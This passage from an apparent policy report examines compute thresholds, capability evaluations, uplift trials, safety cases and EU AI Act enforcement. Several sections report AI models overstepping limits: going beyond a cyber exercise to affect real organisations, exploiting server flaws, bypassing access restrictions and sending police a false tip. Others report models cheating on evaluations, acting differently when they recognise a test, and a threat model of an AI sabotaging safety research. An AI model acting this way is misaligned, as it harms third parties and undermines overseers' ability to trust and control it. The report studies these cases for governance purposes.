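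The last row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast. It implies that one H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could train the equal of a 2023 frontier model in about a day and a half, the time it takes to perform 4.6 x 10^19 operations. A rate of 60 may describe how quickly others catch up just after a new capability appears, when they can copy the leader's methods and train on its outputs. The lower rates seem safer for planning over several years, but a government worried about the first year after a dangerous capability appears can't dismiss the high ones.

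There is also doubt about what these rates measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents extrapolated evidence that two changes account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The benefit of both grows with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If many gains are like this, somebody with a small cluster benefits less than the average rate suggests, and a model far below a threshold is less likely to catch up with those above it.

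According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if the gains reach small developers, people could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one, control through compute would probably become infeasible.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency 3.22-fold, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year, but a threshold set in FLOP counts only the growth in training compute.

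### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 x (37 x 10^9) x (14.8 x 10^12) ≈ 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, yet DeepSeek reported higher scores than Llama's on most benchmarks. If efficiency improves 3.22-fold a year, ordinary progress would explain only a 1.6-fold reduction in compute over five months, and the actual reduction was nearly twelvefold. Part of the difference arises because Llama uses all its parameters for every token and was an inefficient way to reach its level of ability.

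DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training accounted for 20% of R1's compute, which would bring the total to about 4.1 x 10^24 FLOP. R1 would therefore stay below the European threshold even if post-training counted toward it.

Training compute can also rank two models from the same company in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 6.4 x 10^25 FLOP. It later estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, a more capable model released six months after GPT-4.5. This does little to weaken the case for using compute as a filter, since a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have covered both models. DeepSeek-V3 is a more serious problem for regulators because it was near the frontier but fell below the threshold.

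### Reinforcement learning and compute used when answering

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 came largely from training after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, one form of this training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and reinforcement learning produced much of the gain.

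The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, helps show how large the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by only 6 points a year among models without reasoning. If Lorica's scores are on the same scale, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years at the slower rate.

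Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this speed-up is real. The researchers fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. On three measures, separate trends for reasoning and other models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times faster. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Skills that are harder to check may have improved more slowly. Finding software flaws is easier to check than planning laboratory work, so the same training compute could increase the risks from these two skills at different rates.

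Reinforcement learning also takes up a growing share of training compute. A forum comment, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggests that xAI used nearly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. If so, a threshold that counted only pre-training would have missed nearly half of the model's training compute.

Training thresholds leave out inference compute, which is tiny for each answer compared with training compute. At 2N operations per token for the forward pass, an answer of 1,000 tokens from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 x 10^13 FLOP, and one that includes 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 7.4 x 10^15. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong, yet it uses only about one 450-millionth of the training compute. Adding up the compute from all of a model's use would not help much to predict capability either, because the total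 depends on how many tokens the model processes, whatever they are for. Since training takes 6N operations per token, total inference compute matches training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

How far compute used at answering time can replace training compute is uncertain. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even a tenth of the effect would matter near a threshold. The capacity to use models this way is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

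### OpenAI's pre-training loss

The best recent data on pre-training come from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of its base models (models that have finished pre-training but not yet gone through reinforcement learning). Pachocki proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

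METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, analysed the figures two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates. OpenAI had measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing. Two straight lines fit the points, with log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The scaling law alone would predict a slowdown, since each further drop in loss takes more compute than the one before.

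One explanation is that OpenAI's researchers, helped by AI, have become much better at pre-training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. This would produce the same bend in the line without any lasting acceleration, and a few months of data can't rule it out. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the bend is a measurement error. It expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, and the figures may not fully correct for that.

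The flat part of the curve is at least as informative for compute thresholds. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come from post-training and reasoning, so anyone tracking only pre-training would have concluded that the company was making no progress.

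Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, which gives it an advantage over a compute figure, but it is a poor replacement for compute in a legal threshold. A developer can forecast loss but can't know it until the model exists, and companies use different test texts and tokens, so their numbers aren't comparable without a common test. Kaplan stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. According to Lorica, Anthropic expects a limit on pre-training to push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

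### Whether an outsider can verify a reported figure

If a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, anyone can recalculate the training compute, although this doesn't verify the inputs. Otherwise, outsiders have to estimate it from indirect evidence. Epoch AI uses reported hardware and training time when it can find them, and for several models it infers compute from benchmark scores.

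The institute tested that last method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 5 at the upper end of the 90% interval. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 x 10^24, which is below it. Across its wider database, Epoch AI rates its "confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. Estimates like these can be used to track a trend across hundreds of models, and they could alert an official to a suspicious report, but they couldn't prove that a company had crossed a legal limit.

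Physical evidence gives a rougher check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers power monitoring usable now for spotting large computations. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. The 20,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would draw about 14 megawatts at their rated power, before cooling. A load that size is hard to hide from a utility, but climate simulations can look the same on a meter, and nobody has published how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that also monitors network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, in tests where nobody tried to disguise the training.

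A meter inside each chip would measure compute more exactly. H100 chips already contain counters that record operations, but their makers designed them to find faults, and software can access and alter them. The paper cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had it. If a government started today, it would have reliable meters in the early 2030s.

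Until then, the practical way to check a company's compute reports is to have an auditor inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving independent auditors access to training processes and to records of how a company divides its compute among projects. It describes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper. An auditor today could find honest mistakes and careless counting, and would make false reporting riskier. Even with meters, verification cannot stop a developer from deliberately keeping a model under a threshold and reporting its compute truthfully.

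### What a pattern across models says about one model

Some of the evidence that compute predicts capability is circular, because researchers derived the compute figures from the same benchmark scores that compute is supposed to predict. Models with published inputs are better evidence, and among them compute clearly predicts capability when the differences in compute are large. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP will almost certainly outperform one trained with 10^22 on most tasks, because no ordinary difference in method makes up for a factor of 10,000. But a model trained with 5 x 10^24 FLOP can easily outperform one trained with 2 x 10^25, only four times as much, if it has better data or more reinforcement learning. The correlation is therefore least informative for models with similar compute, which are the ones a threshold has to separate.

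How capable a model is for a given amount of training compute also depends on when it was trained. At the 3.22-fold annual rate, a model trained today with 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, has the same effective compute as a 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP model built with the methods of three years ago. Compute is therefore more useful for comparing models of the same year than for setting a threshold meant to indicate the same capability in 2023 and 2026.

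Among models from the same year, one trained with 3 x 10^25 FLOP will probably beat one trained with 3 x 10^23 FLOP on most tests. But the model trained with less compute may still be more helpful to someone growing a pathogen if its developer trained it for biology.

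## What evaluations of models can and cannot show about risk

Finding out whether a particular model would help someone grow a pathogen requires testing it. But test results are only one input to a risk evaluation, which has several steps.

### From threat model to safety case

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm and what would have to happen for that harm to occur. In a common threat model in biology, a novice tries to make a virus with a chatbot's help. In one that Anthropic wrote for Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model working inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

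Many capability tests are sets of questions with known answers, which testers can easily rerun on each new model. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. Experts then try to draw out harmful behaviour that standard questions don't reveal, for instance by rewording requests the model has refused, or by giving it tools and an opportunity to misuse them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

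Tests of what a model knows do not show whether people can use that knowledge. To measure this, researchers randomly assign participants to work either with the model or with only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift.

Testers also attack safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated way to find inputs that defeat even the best-defended systems. If anyone can download a model, only safeguards inside the model are of much use, because users can remove the rest. In October 2026, the institute found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked well for protein models, but that further training might undo the effect.

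The last step is a safety case, which UK AISI defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The simplest kind argues that the model can't do the harmful thing, so its safeguards hardly matter. Once tests show that the model can do it, the developer has to base the argument on the safeguards or on how the model tends to behave.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an argument of the second kind for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They concluded that the risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The full text (Anthropic, 2025) examines the possible pathways to catastrophe one at a time. The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was strongly reassuring about pathways that require long,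 reliable and undetected work, but less so about harm from a single action. This structure makes the argument easier to criticise than a general assurance, because readers can see which pathway has the least evidence.

### Two kinds of uplift trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves, and the staff who assessed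 their samples didn't know who had used a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also finished about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

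So few people finished that the main comparison is weak. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks, and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for the models and users of mid-2025, but doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still be worrying.

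A trial of computer-based tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using them to their full potential. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

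The two trials are compatible, since a person can get the right answer on a screen and still contaminate the cells. The physical trial is better evidence for a threat model whose final step is laboratory work, but the models it tested are now well over a year old. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, says four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

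METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards on models already in use. This wouldn't work for a downloadable model, because the developer can't take it back.

### Hacking tests and the effort of the testers

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The institute also uses a finer measure, the time horizon. It estimates how long human experts would need for each task, then finds the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

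UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks this figure across successive models. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the figure was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the implied annual growth from less than threefold to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so the suite could no longer measure its limit.

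The institute also builds simulated networks for models to attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them, a corporate network, in six of ten attempts. It also solved a second network, which no model, including the earlier version, had solved before, in three of ten attempts. A test result may therefore not hold even for the next version of the same model. Neither network has anyone defending it, so the results don't show how the model would do against a company that responds to attacks.

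All the time horizons above come from tests in which a model could use at most 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI chose a low limit to compare models over time. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. No model completed the corporate network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

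A low token limit affects the hardest tests most. The tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work, so a model runs out of tokens first on the tasks that matter most for risk. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no point at which more compute stopped helping. On a set of medical questions, however, the models UK AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget, probably because they couldn't check their own answers as they can when they write code.

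A failed test shows only that the model failed with the tokens, tools and instructions it had. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the test procedure and plotting capability against the compute used. If the curve is still rising when testing stops, the last score is a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Comparing a result with a limit

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once a model can complete eight-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time. The frontier model in UK AISI's analysis reaches that success rate on two-hour tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and on 14-hour tasks with 50 million. It would therefore be far below the threshold on the smaller budget and far above it on the larger one. A capability threshold needs to specify how much effort testers must make, because a developer that can choose the budget can largely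 determine the result.

A risk threshold requires much more information. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the 95% interval for the rate of completing all three tasks with access to models runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate. The internet group's rate was 6.6%, so access to models could have led to anything from five fewer successes to 11 more per 100 novices. To estimate a yearly risk of mass death, an analyst would still have to multiply this effect by the number of people who try and by the chance that success in these tasks leads to a working weapon. No trial measures either number. An official therefore could not honestly certify that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year.

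A red line needs no estimate of probability, but it is easier to show that a model has crossed one than that it hasn't. One example is a ban on attacking real computers without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Those runs are enough to show that this model crossed the line in this setting. But if all 43 runs had been clean, the true rate of violations could still have been almost 7%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an incident.

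### Harm caused by testing

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes other incidents, in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

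Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Internet access is also no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber tests. Both precautions seem right, but they make the tests less realistic, because testers can't see what a model would do on the real internet. In an earlier review of incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic could hardly have learned this from a test without internet access. Testers will probably have to build better imitations of the internet, which will make evaluation more expensive as models improve.

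### Who grades the model

Other errors are harder to correct by spending more on tests. UK AISI found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score can overstate ability. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for this reason, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Tests given only in English can miss failures in other languages.

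Developers currently have most of the discretion in judging how much these errors matter. Anthropic wrote the safety case for its own models and had METR review it. METR later agreed to investigate the testing incidents, at first for eight weeks. This is more outside scrutiny than a company has to accept, but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that such reviews depend on private contracts, and that developers can strongly influence their timing, their scope and what the reviewers publish.

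The paper proposes regular audits instead. Every frontier developer would start at the lowest of four levels of assurance, which matches the best current practice. The leading companies would soon move to the second, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. Their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, as happened with the later version of Mythos Preview. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. Auditors would be overseen by a public body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American companies' accounts.

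Audits like these would solve much of the problem of developers grading their own models. They would not make the tests more informative, since an independent auditor who stops at 2.5 million tokens gets the same misleading score as the developer. An audit also needs a standard to judge the company against, and if the only standard is the company's own safety policy, the company still decides how much risk the public bears.

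Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, the state commonly defines the acceptable risk, companies have to show that they meet it, and inspectors check. The US nuclear regulator requires operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 a year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. A group of 100 reactors exactly at the first limit would average one damaged core a century. France's limit is stricter.

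Aviation has numerical limits too. For large airliners, American and European regulators accept a fault that would destroy the aircraft only if they expect it to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Medicines regulators judge from a company's trials whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. They set no single numerical limit, and accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill.

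Behrens and Özcan find that AI governance, unlike nuclear regulation, relies mainly on companies governing themselves under loosely defined conditions. Some laws now require developers to evaluate their models, but a government that wanted to copy the nuclear limits would lack the necessary data. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and nobody has equivalent figures for a language model.

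British nuclear regulation looks easier to adapt because it relies less on numerical limits. Operators submit a safety case for the regulator to review. It lists the hazards and argues that reducing them further would cost far more than it was worth. An AI regulator could require a safety case from a developer today. It could also set a limit that a trial can check, such as a maximum rise in the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks. METR's post gives an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a finding that would matter for policy, and a trial with 150 people would probably detect an increase that large.

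### Could evaluation replace the compute threshold?

Evaluation measures danger more directly than compute does, so a government might prefer to drop the compute threshold and test models instead. It could fully evaluate every new model, or give every model a quick test and fully evaluate only those that do well. The table compares both options with fully evaluating only the models above a compute threshold. Its figures are illustrative. Developers release 1,000 models a year, 30 of them above the threshold. A full evaluation costs $2 million, about as much as the biology trial. A quick test costs $20,000, and 50 models do well enough on it to be fully evaluated.

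| Rule | Yearly cost | Timing | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of every model | $2 billion | The authority can't tell in advance which models need the most attention | Dangers that even full tests don't reveal |
| Full evaluation above a compute threshold | $60 million | The authority knows before training whom to test | The same dangers, and capable models trained with little compute |
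| Quick test for all, full evaluation for some | $120 million | The authority learns after training whom to test | The same dangers, and models that do well only when testers try hard |

A shortage of people, as much as of money, makes it infeasible to test every model. METR's post describes a lack of skilled staff, not cost, as the main obstacle to more trials. If each evaluation took four people a year, 1,000 evaluations would need 4,000 specialists. The dollar figure is probably too high, since adding another model to an existing trial costs little, but even a tenth of it would be spent mostly on models that pose no serious danger.

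The quick test is more promising, and it would probably have identified DeepSeek-V3, which fell below the European threshold. But testers would keep its cost down mainly by limiting tokens, which would lead them to underestimate the best models. In UK AISI's results, the larger budget raised time horizons by a factor of six or seven. A quick test at the smaller budget would therefore need a cutoff of little more than an hour to identify models that can do eight-hour tasks. The factor is also larger for newer models, so the authority would have to keep checking it against full evaluations.

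Compute still has the advantage that a developer can report it before training. If the authority relied on a quick test alone, it would not learn that a model needed a full evaluation until the company was ready to release it, which would be too late to require protection against theft during training.

Testing only the largest models also gives some warning of what smaller models will later be able to do. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the leading downloadable models were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If testers find a dangerous hacking ability at the frontier, governments and software companies have perhaps half a year before anybody can download a model that has it. The gap was longer in 2025, at six to ten months. Tests of the largest models don't give this warning for specialised biology models, which can be dangerous without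 following the general frontier.

Evaluation therefore can't replace the compute threshold for deciding whom to prepare for, but a quick test could catch some of what the threshold misses. In the example, the authority might fully evaluate the 30 largest models and give the quick test to the next 200 and to any model trained mainly on biological data. If ten of the 200 did well enough to need a full evaluation, the total would be about $84 million, plus the cost of testing the biology models. The rule would have to fix the token budget and tools for the quick test, because a developer could otherwise avoid a full evaluation by giving its model too few tokens or tools to score well.

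## Compute thresholds in force in the European Union, the United States and South Korea

Lawmakers chose their compute thresholds before most of this evidence existed. In October 2023, President Biden signed the American executive order, which set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. European negotiators agreed on 10^25 that December, nine months before OpenAI released o1. California and South Korea later chose 10^26 for laws that took effect in January 2026. These laws have a short record, but it gives some idea of which companies a threshold covers and what officials learn from using one.

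### Europe's two thresholds

Besides the better-known threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union has a lower one: under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the chips for a run of that size cost about $70,000. The developer has to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It doesn't have to notify anyone or evaluate the model for systemic risk.

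The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because models with about a billion parameters typically take that much compute to train, but its own examples show that parameter count and compute are only loosely related. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens falls below the threshold, at 7.5 x 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens exceeds it, at 1.3 x 10^23 FLOP. The criterion is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

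The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists four further duties: evaluating the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour; assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; and protecting the model and its hardware against theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the lighter duties but not from these. None of these duties requires the developer to get the Commission's approval before release.

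A developer that disputes the presumption has to prove its case, and the duties apply while the Commission considers it. The test is whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so exceptions become easier to justify as more advanced models appear. If the largest training runs now use about 5 x 10^27 FLOP, a company that trains a model with 2 x 10^25 uses 1/250 as much compute and would have a good argument. Exceptions could therefore correct some of the effects of an outdated threshold, but each developer has to argue separately and officials have to read every submission.

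Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power could cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which was near the frontier but used only about 4 x 10^24 FLOP. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

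The answer depends on the Commission noticing capable models trained below the threshold, and the lighter duties don't always help it do so. A developer that releases a model under a free licence, without charging for it, may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities. A capable open model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could therefore reach the market without its developer having to send the Commission anything.

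Timing also limits the coverage. Developers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. That probably includes most of the 33 models that Epoch AI had found above the threshold by mid-2025. The guidelines extend this grace period to a model's whole lifecycle and treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. Read literally, they give the developer of a reasoning model released in 2026 until August 2027 to comply if it built the model on a base model it first marketed in 2024. Since much recent progress has come from post-training, this could delay the rules for some very capable models.

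### Which compute counts in Europe

The AI Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, say the compute total includes activities meant to make a model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines turn this into rules for counting compute. They show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes different rules, which have no legal force.

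Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 x 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed 99.8% of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar structure, because the model generates many attempts for every update.

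The two sets of rules differ most on synthetic data. The study would leave out the compute used to generate data that other models could reuse, partly so that a company that makes its own data isn't treated worse than one that buys it. The Commission counts that compute unless the data are publicly accessible. The Commission's rule seems closer to the law's wording, but it lets a developer that publishes its synthetic data report a lower total for the same model.

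Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a bigger gap in the European threshold because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model and 5 x 10^24 to train a student on the teacher's answers. The student's total is 5 x 10^24 plus the compute used to generate any answers that aren't publicly available, even though much of its ability comes from the teacher. The student would probably fall below the threshold, although the teacher would be covered if the company put it on the market.

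A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares the many businesses that fine-tune models for their own use. But DeepSeek needed only about a quarter of V3's compute to turn it into R1, by the estimate given earlier. An outside company that did the same work would have produced a leading reasoning model without taking on those duties.

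Erben and colleagues would also require developers to estimate compute from both the hardware and the model's design, and to report the geometric mean. In their data the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the design gives 9 x 10^24 FLOP and the hardware gives 1.26 x 10^25, the geometric mean is about 1.06 x 10^25, just over the threshold of 10^25. The Commission lets developers choose either method, so this company could honestly report a figure above or below the threshold. A large difference between two reported estimates would also alert officials to possible undercounting, which they can't detect from a single figure.

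The study would excuse developers from tracking minor operations in detail if these add up to less than 20% of total compute, to reduce paperwork. That share seemed small enough in 2025, but R1's post-training was already at about 20%, and developers have since put more compute into post-training.

### What the AI Office has learned

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could receive notifications from August 2025 but could not penalise anyone for another year. The law requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. Such a list would show which developers the threshold covers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office's summary of the first year, says the Office has received information and held "technical compliance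 dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risk, but it does not give the number of notifications, name any model or mention any designation.

Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that describes how to comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent company that hasn't signed. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. The code partly makes up for the lack of official technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. The law therefore requires evaluation without a standard for how hard testers must try, although the results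 on token budgets show that their effort can determine the outcome.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, and order a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses to provide information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

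The Office quickly used the first of these powers, sending formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who may be its best source on undeclared training because nobody outside a company can yet measure the company's compute reliably.

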